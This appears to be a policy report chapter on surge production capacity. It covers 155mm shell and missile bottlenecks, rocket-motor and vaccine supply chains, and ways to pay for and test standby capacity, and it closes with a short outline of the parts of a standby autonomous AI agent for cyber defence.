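The agreements themselves provide no money. The Army's budget director said the 2027 request fully funds its agreements and contractors will face penalties for delays, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s FY ‘27 Budget Backs Munitions Boost Frameworks*. But Congress still has to approve the request, and 2,936 of the 3,203 PAC-3 MSE interceptors depend on a separate spending bill that may not pass. Without that bill, the request would cover only 267 interceptors, fewer than the 341 requested the year before, while Lockheed Martin was building a factory to make 2,000 a year.

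## Finding the slowest stage: artillery shells and scarce components

Lockheed Martin hopes to build 2,000 PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year, and each will need a rocket motor and a seeker from other companies. Lockheed is placing a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple seeker production, and Northrop Grumman has become a second supplier of the motors, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. If 1,200 seekers arrive in a year, the new factory can build only 1,200 interceptors.

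A chain of stages produces no more than its slowest stage. If stage $i$ can deliver $c_i$ items a month, and each finished unit uses up $a_i$ of them, monthly output $Q$ is

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{c_1}{a_1}, \frac{c_2}{a_2}, \dots, \frac{c_n}{a_n}\right)$$

If a bakery's mixer makes dough for 15 loaves an hour and its oven can bake 40, the bakery produces 15 loaves an hour. A second oven would add nothing. A mixer four times as fast would raise output to 40 loaves instead of 60, because the oven would then be the slowest stage. If a fifth of those loaves burn, each good loaf takes 1.25 places in the oven, and output falls to 32 good loaves an hour.

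### From steel bar to finished shell

The standard American artillery shell, the M795, is 155 mm across. Workers saw steel bars into blocks, heat them to about 1,800 degrees Fahrenheit and press them into hollow tubes. Once a tube has cooled, inspectors check its dimensions, and machines cut it to shape and press one end into a nose. Workers then heat-treat the shell, machine it a final time and paint it, according to the U.S. Army's *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts*. The empty steel body weighs about 75 pounds.

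The body then goes to another plant, where workers fill it with explosive, fit the remaining parts and pack it for shipping. The Army calls this work "load, assemble and pack" and counts filling and final assembly as one stage because the same plants do both. The gun crew later adds a fuze and loads a separate propellant charge, both made in other factories.

### The American expansion

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States made about 14,000 155mm artillery shells a month. The Pentagon set a target of 100,000 a month by October 2025. During 2025 an Army spokesman said that output was 40,000 a month and that the target had moved to mid-2026, blaming supply chains and raw materials, among other things (Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*).

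In July 2026 the Department of War's inspector general published an audit of the expansion, *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). It put output at 36,000 shells a month as of March, a little over a third of the target, and called production of the shells' metal bodies "the limiting factor", according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). Four plants make the bodies or have contracts to make them. The figures below come from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

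| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The plan had a margin of only 1 per cent, so it could succeed only if all four plants reached their rates on time. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all four would was about 41 per cent.

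The three working plants made 46,000 bodies a month, but only 36,000 shells were finished. The difference equals the Canadian plant's output, so the Army may have left the Canadian bodies out of its count, or those bodies may have been waiting to be filled. The inspector general also found that the Army had missed its goal for filling and assembly. Body production is clearly too low to reach 100,000 shells a month, but filling may have been the slowest stage in March 2026.

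When the audit came out, the Army confirmed that output was still 36,000 and said it expected 71,000 by September, according to CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026). That would require Scranton and Ingersoll to reach their planned rates within a few months. No official September figure seems to have appeared.

A slow production line matters more when stocks are low. Since the war in Ukraine began, the United States has drawn more than 3.6 million shells from its stocks for donations to Ukraine, foreign sales and training (Altman 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). Replacing them would take more than eight years at 36,000 a month and three years at 100,000, if the Army used none in the meantime.

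### A warm line that could not reach the planned rate

Shell production never stopped, so nobody had to bring workers out of retirement or hunt for old drawings, as Raytheon had to for the Stinger. The Scranton plant has made metal parts for weapons continuously since 1963, according to its operator (General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Projectile and Mortar Metal Parts*). Shell output rose by about 157 per cent in four years, a larger increase than for any of Loidolt's four missiles in two years.

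The extra 22,000 shells a month were only about a quarter of the increase the Army wanted. A warm line can quickly reach the full capacity of its existing machines, but the Army's target was about seven times the old output. The rest had to come from new presses and furnaces, which take years to order, install and adjust.

Scranton's output may not have grown. An undated Army article describes a project that raised the plant's 155 mm line from 12,000 to 15,000 shells a month, the rate the inspector general found in March 2026. If that project came before the war, nearly all the growth since then came from Wilkes-Barre and Ingersoll. The inspector general blamed trouble with upgrading Scranton's equipment.

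### The Mesquite plant

The Army issued the first contract for Mesquite in November 2022. General Dynamics, which also runs the two Pennsylvania plants, proposed buying a production line that the Turkish company Repkon already had available. The machines were designed for the M107, an older shell made of different steel. Army officials knew this was risky, but they expected adapting existing machines to be faster than ordering new ones for the M795.

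The plant opened in May 2024 and had made no acceptable shell bodies by March 2026. The inspector general puts the Army's spending by then at $469 million, while the Army gives the cost as $533 million. ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former company and government employees, reports that the machines often cracked the steel and that nobody from the Army or General Dynamics had seen a complete Repkon line running. The Army had ordered three lines before it knew whether one would work. General Dynamics says ProPublica's reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances".

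Such a risk was not unreasonable in itself. AstraZeneca also took a risk when it made doses before its trials had finished, but other developers were working on other vaccines. The Army put about 30 per cent of its planned capacity into one unproven process and had no alternative if it failed. It could have ordered one Repkon line and bought conventional equipment, like Scranton's, for the rest. The conventional lines would have arrived later than the Army hoped, but possibly earlier than anything Mesquite will deliver.

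General Dynamics is now investing its own money, reportedly $200 million, to finish the plant with machines from another supplier. The Army currently plans to get 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from new sources by December 2028. With the 71,000 planned elsewhere, the total is exactly 100,000, which still leaves no margin. The inspector general objected that the Army had not explained how Mesquite would get from zero to its new rate.

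### When the limit moves

The Army expects to be able to fill and assemble 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, using a modernised plant in Iowa and new ones in Kansas and Arkansas. A year later, even if everything goes to plan, it will have only 100,000 shell bodies a month to fill. Some spare capacity in a stage is useful as insurance, but the extra 40,000 a month of filling and assembly capacity cannot increase output until forges make more steel bodies.

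France may be about to make the same mistake. It made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes 60,000 a year, and on 12 November 2026 the defence procurement agency ordered an expansion to 150,000 by 2029. The order will fund a new explosive-casting installation and two more units for machining the hollow shell bodies. But Forges de Tarbes, the only French company able to forge those bodies, went into receivership 17 days before the order. Officials are talking to four possible buyers for the company, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026).

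Firing more shells also wears out more gun barrels. The United States makes large howitzer barrels at a single arsenal in Watervliet, New York. A 2024 budget document estimated that Ukraine's heavy firing created demand for more than 30 barrels a month for one type of howitzer, more than Watervliet could make. The Army began looking for more manufacturers in October 2026 and wants up to 10 barrels a month within three years, according to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026). If Ukraine's need stayed the same, 10 barrels a month would meet less than a third of it.

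Planners would find such limits earlier if they followed each chain through to the soldier who uses the product. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in November 2026 that the Pentagon has no "overarching plan" linking production to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). As an example, it cited the Army's decision to expand 155 mm production without assessing total munitions needs. The GAO warned that this approach could leave the Pentagon with too many of some weapons and too few of others (El Español, 2026, *La guerra con Irán agrava el déficit de munición de EEUU*).

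### Rocket motors and the suppliers behind them

Nearly every major American missile uses a *solid rocket motor*, a case of solid fuel that burns and drives hot gas out through a nozzle. The fuel is a rubbery mixture of aluminium powder, a binder and ammonium perchlorate, which supplies oxygen. Between 1995 and 2017 the number of American makers of these motors fell from six to two, now parts of Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, according to Govini, a defence software firm cited in Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026).

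Several companies have entered the motor market, but the two existing makers buy many parts from the same few suppliers, and the newcomers might too. Chris Kubasik, the head of L3Harris, argues that the country needs more makers of nozzles, igniters and cases, because a third motor company would only wait for the same parts. Kubasik has an interest in keeping competitors out, but executives at Anduril, one of those competitors, also expect bottlenecks if everybody relies on the same suppliers.

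Govini identifies only one US source of ammonium perchlorate, American Pacific Corporation. In October 2025 an explosion at another shared supplier, Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee, killed 16 people. The company had supplied explosive materials to both American motor makers and to Nammo, a Norwegian firm that makes motors for some American weapons. A buyer that had split its orders among all three motor makers would still have depended on the building that exploded.

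Replacing a lost supplier takes longer than finding a company that makes the same chemical. A propellant has 10 to 12 carefully balanced ingredients, and a different aluminium powder can change how it burns. Andy Davis, an engineering executive at Nammo, said the maker may have to redevelop the mixture and then requalify the propellant, the motor and possibly the whole missile.

Helicon Chemical, a small Florida company, wants to become the second supplier of a binder that most solid rocket motors use. It estimates that it could start supplying customers 18 months to two years after it receives funding. In January 2026 it was still waiting for a $15 million Pentagon contract that a budget dispute had held up, even though Congress had provided $742 million for rocket motors the year before.

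Sometimes a modest investment in the right supplier is enough to speed up the slowest stage. L3Harris paid for tooling at a company that makes motor cases and reports that the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000 per cent. It also reports that tooling for a nozzle supplier raised capacity by 350 per cent. These are L3Harris's own figures, and it doesn't give the starting rates, which may have been tiny. Anduril taught one of its nozzle suppliers to make motor cases on machines the supplier already owned.

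Measuring surge capacity one weapon at a time is also misleading when weapons share parts. Suppose a supplier can make 300 nozzles a month, and three missile types use 80 each. Output of any one type could rise to 140 a month, a 75 per cent increase, if the other two stayed the same. If all three rose together, each could reach only 100, a 25 per cent increase. A war is likely to raise demand for all of them at once, so a budget table that showed a 75 per cent increase for each type would overstate their combined surge capacity, even though each figure would be correct on its own.

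Military programmes also compete with commercial customers for electronics. The GAO found that a shortage of components such as circuit boards helped delay the first launch of a US missile-warning satellite programme from September 2026 to May 2027. It attributed the shortage to military and private satellite fleets growing at the same time, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO Flags Space Force Satellite Supply Chain Risks*.

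Buying a finished weapon from a single company carries the same risk. By July 2026 the US Army had received 180 of the 11,947 new tank rounds it was due from Northrop Grumman. The round replaces four older types that are no longer produced. The inspector general advised the Army to decide when to stop relying on one supplier for critical ammunition, according to UA.News' *US Army received only 1.5% of planned new tank rounds*. A second supplier also has to stay independent. ProPublica reports that the Army contracted with a small Pennsylvania firm to widen its sources of shell bodies, but General Dynamics bought the firm in 2020.

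### Shortages behind the COVID-19 vaccines

Making the mRNA was seldom the slowest stage in 2020 and 2021. The scarce ingredients included the fats, or *lipids*, in the particles that carry it. One of these lipids is a specially designed molecule that few companies had made in quantity, because the first approved medicine to use such particles, in 2018, was for a rare disease. In late 2020 Pfizer cut its production target for that year from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because its supply of raw materials was growing more slowly than expected.

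Many vaccine plants also depended on *single-use equipment* that workers discard after each batch, such as filters and the sterile plastic bags that line tanks. This equipment saves weeks of cleaning and lets a factory switch products quickly, so response capacity often relies on it. But mRNA, viral-vector and protein vaccines all need some of the same bags and filters, so developers that had chosen different platforms to spread their risk still competed for supplies.

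The US government used the Defense Production Act to put its own vaccine orders first. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, the head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly appealed to President Biden to allow exports of raw materials. American officials denied banning exports, but suppliers with full order books had to fill the priority orders before foreign ones. Priority powers redirect scarce parts without increasing the supply, and a country that plans to import its bags in an emergency has to expect the exporter to use those powers.

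Filling vials was another constraint. In January 2021 the French company Sanofi, whose own vaccine was late, agreed to fill more than 100 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Regulators allowed health workers to take six doses instead of five from each Pfizer-BioNTech vial, which raised the supply by 20 per cent without new machinery. The sixth dose usually required a syringe that wastes very little liquid, and some places then ran short of them.

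### Storing the slow parts

A bridging stock can cost much less if the planner stores only the input that is slowest to make. In the invented example, the nearly idle line needs a stock of 1,440 finished units, of which 960 cover its slow climb to 100 a month. Suppose the rocket motor is the only reason the climb is slow, and every other stage could reach 100 a month after the first six months.

The planner would then need 480 finished missiles for those six months and 960 motors to cover the rise in production. If a motor costs 15 per cent of the price of a missile, the motors cost as much as 144 missiles. The whole stock then costs as much as 624 missiles instead of 1,440, and at 10 per cent a year the annual holding cost falls from the price of 144 missiles to that of about 62.

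The time saved depends on identifying the slow input correctly. If production of nozzles for the missile's steering system also took two years to increase, the 960 motors would sit in storage while the line waited for nozzles. Running the line faster in a surge test would reveal this, but a survey of suppliers might not. Motors also age, and a redesign can make them useless. Basic materials such as steel or aluminium powder keep their value better because several weapons can use them, but stockpiling them saves less time.

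Planners can also use Libicki's rule for foreign parts to size the reserve of an ingredient with a single supplier, if they count use at the emergency rate. For the binder that Helicon wants to make, that could mean two years' supply. In 2025 Nammo discovered that the only maker of one of its propellant ingredients was going out of business. Small chemical firms sometimes close before their defence customers notice and can place a final order, so a buyer holding two years' supply could learn of a closure late and still have time to respond.

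Lifetime purchases of chips also need to be sized for the emergency rate. If a manufacturer buys 5,000 chips to build 500 missiles a year for ten years, and a war raises production to 2,000 a year, the chips run out after two and a half years, just as a new factory would be reaching full speed. A buyer that wants to be able to raise production in an emergency has to pay for chips it may never use, or design a replacement circuit before the chips run out.

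Some buyers already hold stocks of this kind. L3Harris has spent more than $250 million paying suppliers early for materials with long lead times and raw materials that are going out of production. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US armed forces, has a Warstopper Program for goods that sell little in peacetime but are needed in large quantities in war, such as nerve-agent antidote injectors. The program can pay for materials and equipment in advance so that manufacturers can raise output, which costs less than stockpiling injectors that expire.

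## Paying for idle capacity and testing that it works

A rocket motor costs little to store once a buyer has paid for it. A production line kept ready for an emergency needs wages, maintenance and inspections every year, even though in most years nobody urgently needs what it makes. In 2023 Cynthia Cook wrote in CSIS's *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy* that the hardest questions in planning a surge are "who is going to pay for it, and how".

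Arms companies rarely pay for idle capacity themselves. The Pentagon is usually the only American buyer of a weapon, so a company that builds spare capacity before it has orders can't use it for anyone else if the orders never come. The spare capacity also raises the company's overheads, and a rival with lower overheads may then win the next contract. Governments that want this capacity have to pay for it in some other way, and they have tried four.

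| Way of paying | What the buyer commits to | Who loses if no emergency comes | Main danger when one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated plant | Building costs, and running costs if the plant is to last | The buyer | The staff have never made the product in quantity |
| Reservation fee | A yearly fee for the right to use a commercial plant | The buyer loses the fee | The owner has better offers, or can't deliver |
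| Multiyear purchase | A set quantity over several years, above the minimum sustaining rate | The buyer, if it has no use for the goods | The line is already full |
| Plant with an ordinary product | Help with building, or steady purchases of the ordinary product | The owner, if the ordinary product stops selling | Switching products takes too long |

### Plants built to wait

In 2012 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signed contracts initially worth about $400 million for three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. Emergent BioSolutions ran one in Baltimore, Novartis one in Holly Springs, North Carolina, and the Texas A&M University System one in College Station. The government shared the cost of building and equipping the centres. In return, it could call on them in an emergency, with a goal of producing 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine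 within four months.

The Baltimore centre was needed in an emergency in 2020. That June, HHS gave Emergent an order worth $628 million, mostly to reserve space for making COVID-19 vaccines, and both AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson had vaccine made at the centre. The same month, government reviewers warned that the plant was short of trained staff and that its quality control needed close attention.

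The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines both use a carrier virus grown in living cells, so a trace of one can ruin a tank of the other. In March 2021 it became public that AstraZeneca's ingredient had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, enough for up to 15 million doses. Emergent, which made both, stopped production in April at the request of the Food and Drug Administration and did not resume until late July. HHS and Emergent ended the contract in November 2021, and the company gave up about $180 million. Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that quality failures had led to the destruction of almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

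The government had kept Emergent's plant on call for eight years, but the plant had little practice making vaccines in bulk. Much of the 2020 money paid for reserved space, which Emergent could provide whether or not the doses were any good. Putting two of the leading vaccines in one building made the loss worse.

Britain's Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre never reached that stage. The government announced the non-profit centre in 2018 with £66 million in funding. During the pandemic it raised this to more than £200 million and tried to bring the opening forward to 2021, but the building was still unfinished when Britain's vaccines began arriving from other factories. In April 2022 the American contract manufacturer Catalent bought it and promised to invest up to £120 million, but reportedly suspended the work within about a year. The public money had covered construction, but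 nobody had committed to buying anything from the centre once it opened or to paying its staff in years without a pandemic.

The Pentagon owns some of its ammunition plants and hires companies to run them, as at Scranton. This keeps a plant open when no company would, but the operating contracts last only five to ten years, and Cook notes that operators may face limits on what they can invest. A company that might lose the plant after five years has little reason to buy a press that takes 12 years to pay for itself.

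### Reserving space in a commercial plant

The European Union rents standby vaccine production capacity under a scheme called EU FAB. In June 2023 the European Commission signed contracts with producers in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. It pays them about €160 million a year to keep capacity ready for mRNA, viral-vector and protein vaccines, and in an emergency the EU can call for up to 325 million doses a year.

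The fee is about €0.50 a year per dose, or €1 for a two-dose course. In the rough calculation from the 2021 vaccine model, standing capacity was worth about $17 a year per course if it brought doses forward by three months. At that value, the fee is worth paying even if the reserved capacity has only about a 1-in-15 chance of working. Even if the $17 is several times too high, the scheme would still be cheap, provided the doses have a reasonable chance of arriving.

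The contract has to hold when the plant's owner has the most reason to break it. If the agreed price is €10 a dose and another buyer offers €25, diverting 50 million doses would earn the owner an extra €750 million. Losing a €25 million annual fee would not deter the owner from doing that. A penalty large enough to prevent it might also discourage companies from signing.

Suppliers can fall short for reasons other than greed. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses to the EU in the first quarter of 2021, a fraction of what the Commission expected, and blamed poor yields at a Belgian plant. Its contract required only "best reasonable efforts". In June a Brussels court ordered the company to deliver another 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose, but by then the worst of the shortage had passed. This was a purchase contract, but a reservation contract with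 the same wording would have the same weakness.

Electricity markets have more experience with paying for standby capacity. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 US states, pays power stations in advance to be available and fines those that fail when it needs them. Even so, about a quarter of its capacity was unavailable during a winter storm in December 2022. The fines came to about $1.8 billion, and a settlement later cut them by almost a third. A buyer of vaccine capacity that has never been activated should expect a higher failure rate than PJM's, because power stations run often and faced severe fines.

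### Buying steadily, and leaving room

In a multiyear purchase, the government pays for capacity by buying the goods it produces. It commits to a quantity for each of several years, and if it cancels early, it usually has to cover some of the company's unrecovered costs.

Suppose an assembly hall costs $100 million and earns $25 million a year above its running costs while it is busy. The company needs four busy years to recover the money, so it won't build if it expects a wartime boom to last three. The government can change that decision by promising to buy for a fourth year or pay $25 million. The promise costs nothing extra if the government was going to keep ordering anyway.

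Congress must approve each of the Pentagon's multiyear contracts and limits how many it allows. These contracts also tie up money that a military service might want for newer weapons, so the buyer has to be fairly sure that it will still want the same weapon in five years.

Orders can also use up the capacity. If a plant can make 100 missiles a month and the army buys 100 a month, the army gets a growing stockpile and no ability to surge. That may be the right choice after a war has emptied the stores. The Pentagon's request for 3,203 PAC-3 MSE interceptors would keep even Lockheed Martin's planned factory full for well over a year, and deliveries could not be sped up much if a new war began during that time. A buyer that wants room to surge has to pay for machines and suppliers beyond what its own orders need, and few contracts explicitly cover this. Loidolt recommends *surge clauses*, which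 give the government the option to speed up production or deliveries, and regular data on surge capacity from suppliers as well as the main contractor.

### Plants that earn their keep

Of the three American vaccine centres, Holly Springs had the most regular work. Its later owner, CSL Seqirus, makes seasonal flu vaccine there for ordinary customers. Experts pick the strains for the northern winter each February, and manufacturers deliver the doses by about September. The staff and suppliers of a flu vaccine plant therefore practise most of a pandemic response every year, funded by vaccine sales.

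Such practice doesn't guarantee speed. When a new H1N1 flu virus appeared in April 2009, American officials at first hoped for about 120 million doses by mid-October, but had fewer than 30 million at the end of that month, when infections were near their peak. The virus grew poorly in the eggs that manufacturers used. Making seasonal vaccine had prepared the factories, but nobody could know the yield of a new strain in advance.

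Britain moved to this model after giving up its own centre. In 2022 it agreed a ten-year partnership in which Moderna would build a plant at Harwell in Oxfordshire and the government would buy Moderna's vaccines. Moderna said the plant could make up to 100 million doses a year and up to 250 million in a pandemic. The model's weakness is that it depends on demand for the company's ordinary products. Moderna's revenue fell from about $19 billion in 2022 to about $3 billion in 2024 as demand for COVID-19 vaccines collapsed. The purchase agreement protects the plant from some of that fall, but British taxpayers still depend on one company finding other mRNA products that people want.

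The US military has a longer-running arrangement of this kind for transport. Airlines commit aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and in exchange get preference for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The Pentagon has called up the fleet three times, in 1990, 2003 and 2021. It works partly because an airliner can carry soldiers without alteration, while a factory that makes tractor parts needs new tooling and approvals before it can make missile parts. The Pentagon is developing a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network of firms that would make this switch, and Loidolt suggests testing it every year, which would show how many of the firms can do it.

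### Why the money fades

Each of these arrangements needs someone to renew the payment in years without an emergency. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that funding for research on pandemic tests, treatments and vaccines had fallen again in fiscal 2024, before the United States, Britain, Germany, France and others made further cuts to health and research budgets in 2025. The decline therefore can't be attributed to one government.

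The largest American losses were programmes begun with pandemic money. Project NextGen started in 2023 with about $5 billion, mostly left over from earlier COVID-19 spending, to develop vaccines that would last longer and cover more variants. The US National Institutes of Health set up nine centres for antiviral drugs in 2022, which also depended on emergency funds. The government closed both programmes in 2025. A programme started with one-off money has no place in the regular budget when that money runs out, and has to compete for one.

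On 5 August 2025 HHS also announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. In May it had withdrawn an award of about $590 million to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines. HHS argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways and said it would support other platforms. Many vaccine scientists objected that the COVID-19 vaccines had prevented a great deal of severe illness and death, which is what a pandemic vaccine most needs to do. Because of a dispute about one use of the platform, its other uses also lost support. In January 2026 the Secretariat judged the 100-day target out of reach in many areas and warned that reliance on a few funders made the whole effort fragile.

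Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, said at the launch that preparedness must be "a strategic investment, not a discretionary expense", according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). But governments have strong reasons to treat it as discretionary. A government that pays for capacity and has no emergency can't point to anything it got for the money. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward a president for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians who cut preparedness spending may be responding to voters.

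Countries also have a reason to wait for each other to pay for vaccine prototypes, because a prototype that one government pays for is useful to all of them.

The Secretariat will itself close in 2027, and one of its priorities for 2026 is to find someone else to run its scorecard. Cullinan (2026), in *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*, reports that two charities, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, fund the Secretariat.

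### Big orders, then cuts

Munitions have gone through the same cycle more often, because wars come more often than pandemics. During the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon tried to triple production of JDAMs, the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones. In the following decade, the campaign against Islamic State drained the stock again, and the Air Force raised output for a time. Between wars, the services tend to cut munitions to pay for something else. They can reduce an order from 300 missiles to 200 without cancelling a programme or closing a base, and the shortfall does no visible harm until the next war.

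Companies have learned to expect orders to fall after a boom. Loidolt finds that they hesitate to invest even in ordinary capacity without a firm order, and that each fall in orders makes it harder for them to keep workers and maintain equipment. They then respond more slowly to the next boom than to the last one, and have more reason to doubt that it will continue.

The offices that manage a surge also lapse. In 2022 the Pentagon had to revive a team, once called the Munitions War Rooms, that identifies what is delaying production. It made the team permanent the following year.

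The GAO's 1981 report *The Defense Industrial Base* describes the cause. Defence officials had known about many of the industrial problems for years, but limited peacetime money went first to current operations. Officials gave factory planning lower priority because they doubted it would help in the first weeks of a war, which they expected to matter most. The GAO replied that no other programme covered the period after the stocks ran out, so the country might be able to fight only a short war.

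### What the paper exercises found

A government can hold an exercise to find out how long its capacity would take to start, instead of waiting for an emergency. In the autumn of 1978 the US military held a one-day mobilization exercise called Petite Nugget and a 21-day one called Nifty Nugget, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness*. Nifty Nugget simulated a sudden attack on NATO by the Soviet Union and its allies. Headquarters staff took part, but no troops moved.

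According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, "almost anything that could have gone wrong did" in the exercise. One official remembered terrible mismatches between the deployments the plans required and those the military could manage. The exercise led to the return of draft registration and to a closer look at the shrinking defence industry.

The Pentagon tested industry again in 1982 with Proud Saber 83, the exercise that showed a six-month surge would add almost nothing to production. Its analysts finished their report in April 1983, and it stayed classified until 2014. Defence budgets were rising at the time of the exercise, so a lack of orders can't fully explain the result.

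The earlier exercise may have led to changes in draft registration but not in spare machine tools or second suppliers because those needed money every year, while registration needed a law and a register. A government study of 35 key munitions in the 2010s found that 98 per cent of the critical components made by lower-level suppliers had only one source each, so the dependence on single subcontractors that Proud Saber's analysts had identified remained about 30 years later.

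Proud Saber was a simulation, and nobody tested its conclusion by building more missiles. Its analysts probably relied at least partly on capacity figures from contractors. If those figures were too high, as the GAO's work suggests, a real surge would have added even less.

### Why reported capacity misleads

In 1977 the GAO reported in *Restructuring Needed of Department of Defense Program for Planning with Private Industry* that contractors' projections of their wartime capacity were "generally unreliable" and that the armed services did little with them. The Pentagon broadly agreed and promised more attention, but when the GAO looked again four years later, it found no significant improvement.

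GAO's *DOD's Industrial Preparedness Program Needs National Policy To Effectively Meet Emergency Needs* (1981) explains why the figures were wrong. Contractors took part voluntarily and without pay. An accurate estimate would have required them to ask every supplier what it could deliver, and the suppliers to ask theirs, so most contractors assumed that parts, materials and skilled workers would be available. The planning did not cover second- and third-level subcontractors. According to earlier studies, planners "assumed resolved" nearly every serious problem, which made the results useless for mobilization.

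Some contractors did list improvements that would have raised output, but the services usually had no money for them. Some planners discouraged such lists because they had neither the staff nor the funds to act on them. The GAO reviewed only a limited sample of items and did not claim that the same faults occurred everywhere, but the Pentagon again agreed with the findings and said that the programme's low priority had made it ineffective.

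*Assessing production capabilities and constraints in the defense industrial base* also discusses problems among suppliers below the main contractor and how far the services could check contractors' data themselves. Checking matters because a company can gain by overstating its capacity if it wants a reservation fee, or by understating it if it wants the government to buy it new machines.

A figure can be wrong even when nobody lies. In 2009, officials expected 120 million doses of flu vaccine because they relied on how flu virus usually grows in a factory. Emergent's plant did have the tanks it had reserved.

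### What a credible test measures

The Secretariat's 2026 report describes the systems for rapid activation as "under-tested" and adds that the real test is whether recent progress works in practice when a threat emerges. To find out, a test has to measure the time from the order to the first usable unit, including the days people spend finding the contract and getting permission to spend money. It also has to start without warning, because a company that knows the date can build up parts and bring in its best staff from other sites.

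A test should count only output that the customer would accept. Emergent could have passed a test that counted litres of vaccine, and the shell plant at Mesquite could have passed one that counted pressed steel, but both failed on quality.

The test also has to last long enough to involve the suppliers. Suppose a plant makes 20 missiles a month and holds 100 sets of parts, enough for five months. Inspectors ask for 100 missiles in a month, and the plant delivers them. It has used all its parts and shown only that it can assemble missiles quickly. The suppliers' speed starts to matter in the second month. If a part takes six months to make, a test of the whole chain needs at least six months.

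Few governments will pay for that on every weapon. A cheaper way is to order only the slow components at the emergency rate and see when they arrive. Loidolt proposes making a chosen munition or component at a faster pace, and the GAO recommended in 1981 that planners study a few vital items in depth instead of thousands superficially. Each supplier should receive orders for all the products that use its parts at the same time, since a war would bring those orders together.

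A buyer that already needs a bridging stock can use the output of a test to build it. If a plant that normally makes 20 missiles a month ran at 100 a month for three months, the army could store the extra 240. It would have bought those missiles anyway, only more slowly, so the additional cost of the test would mostly be overtime and hurried deliveries.

Tests have to be repeated because capacity decays without anyone noticing. Suppose that each year brings a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault, such as a supplier closing or a certificate expiring. The chance that the capacity still works after $n$ years without a test is

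$$P = 0.8^{n}$$

The chance is 80 per cent after one year, about 33 per cent after five and about 11 per cent after ten. The 20 per cent annual rate is invented, but even at 5 per cent a year the chance falls to about 60 per cent after a decade. An annual test stops the decline only if somebody repairs the faults it finds. Loidolt therefore wants Congress to authorise a fund for fixing the bottlenecks that exercises expose. He also wants to pay companies to take part, which removes one reason for the careless answers of the 1970s.

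The buyer can also tie part of the reservation fee to the test result, so that a plant that fails loses money before an emergency instead of during one. Officials may resist, because a failed test embarrasses whoever signed the contract, and they can easily make the next test less demanding. Someone outside the programme should therefore choose the test date and count the units produced.

Whether to publish the results is a harder choice. Congress might fund repairs more readily if it could see that a missile line had taken nine months to respond, but an enemy would learn the same thing. Vaccine programs have less to hide, and the published day-by-day account of Uganda's 2025 trial shows how useful an open record can be.

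The United States may soon hold another large exercise. The 2026 defence authorisation act orders a study of mobilization modelled on Nifty Nugget, and a report whose main author is Katherine Kuzminski had recommended full exercises across the government every two years, according to Army Times' *What is Nifty Nugget?*. If the new exercise also stays within headquarters, it can test decisions and legal powers but not whether the factories' figures are correct.

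## What a standby AI capability consists of and how fast each part can start

A surprise test of a missile line starts with an order for missiles, but a power company testing a standby AI capability would first have to work out what to order. For example, its security team might use bounded AI tools and want an autonomous AI agent in reserve. During an attack, the agent would search the records of thousands of computers for signs of the intruder, disconnect the affected machines and replace stolen passwords, without waiting for someone to approve each step.

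The reserve would need six parts:

1. A current model that can act autonomously.
2. Adaptation and tools, meaning instructions about this particular network and the software through which the model reads records and issues commands.
3. Connections and permissions in the systems it will defend.
4. Computing power to run it.
5. Evidence that it behaves safely.
6. Operators who know how to supervise it and stop it.

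Nobody seems to have measured how long a defender takes to assemble these parts. Barnett and Scher list a related question as open: how long an actor would need to build an AI data centre or reach a given level of model capability. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has ordinary security staff but none of the six parts.

| Part | Time to obtain from nothing | What puts it out of date |
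|---|---|---|
| Model | Minutes if on general sale, weeks if the supplier vets customers | Better models, new restrictions from the supplier |
| Adaptation and tools | Weeks to months | A change of model or of the network |
| Connections and permissions | Months | New equipment, expired passwords, staff changes |
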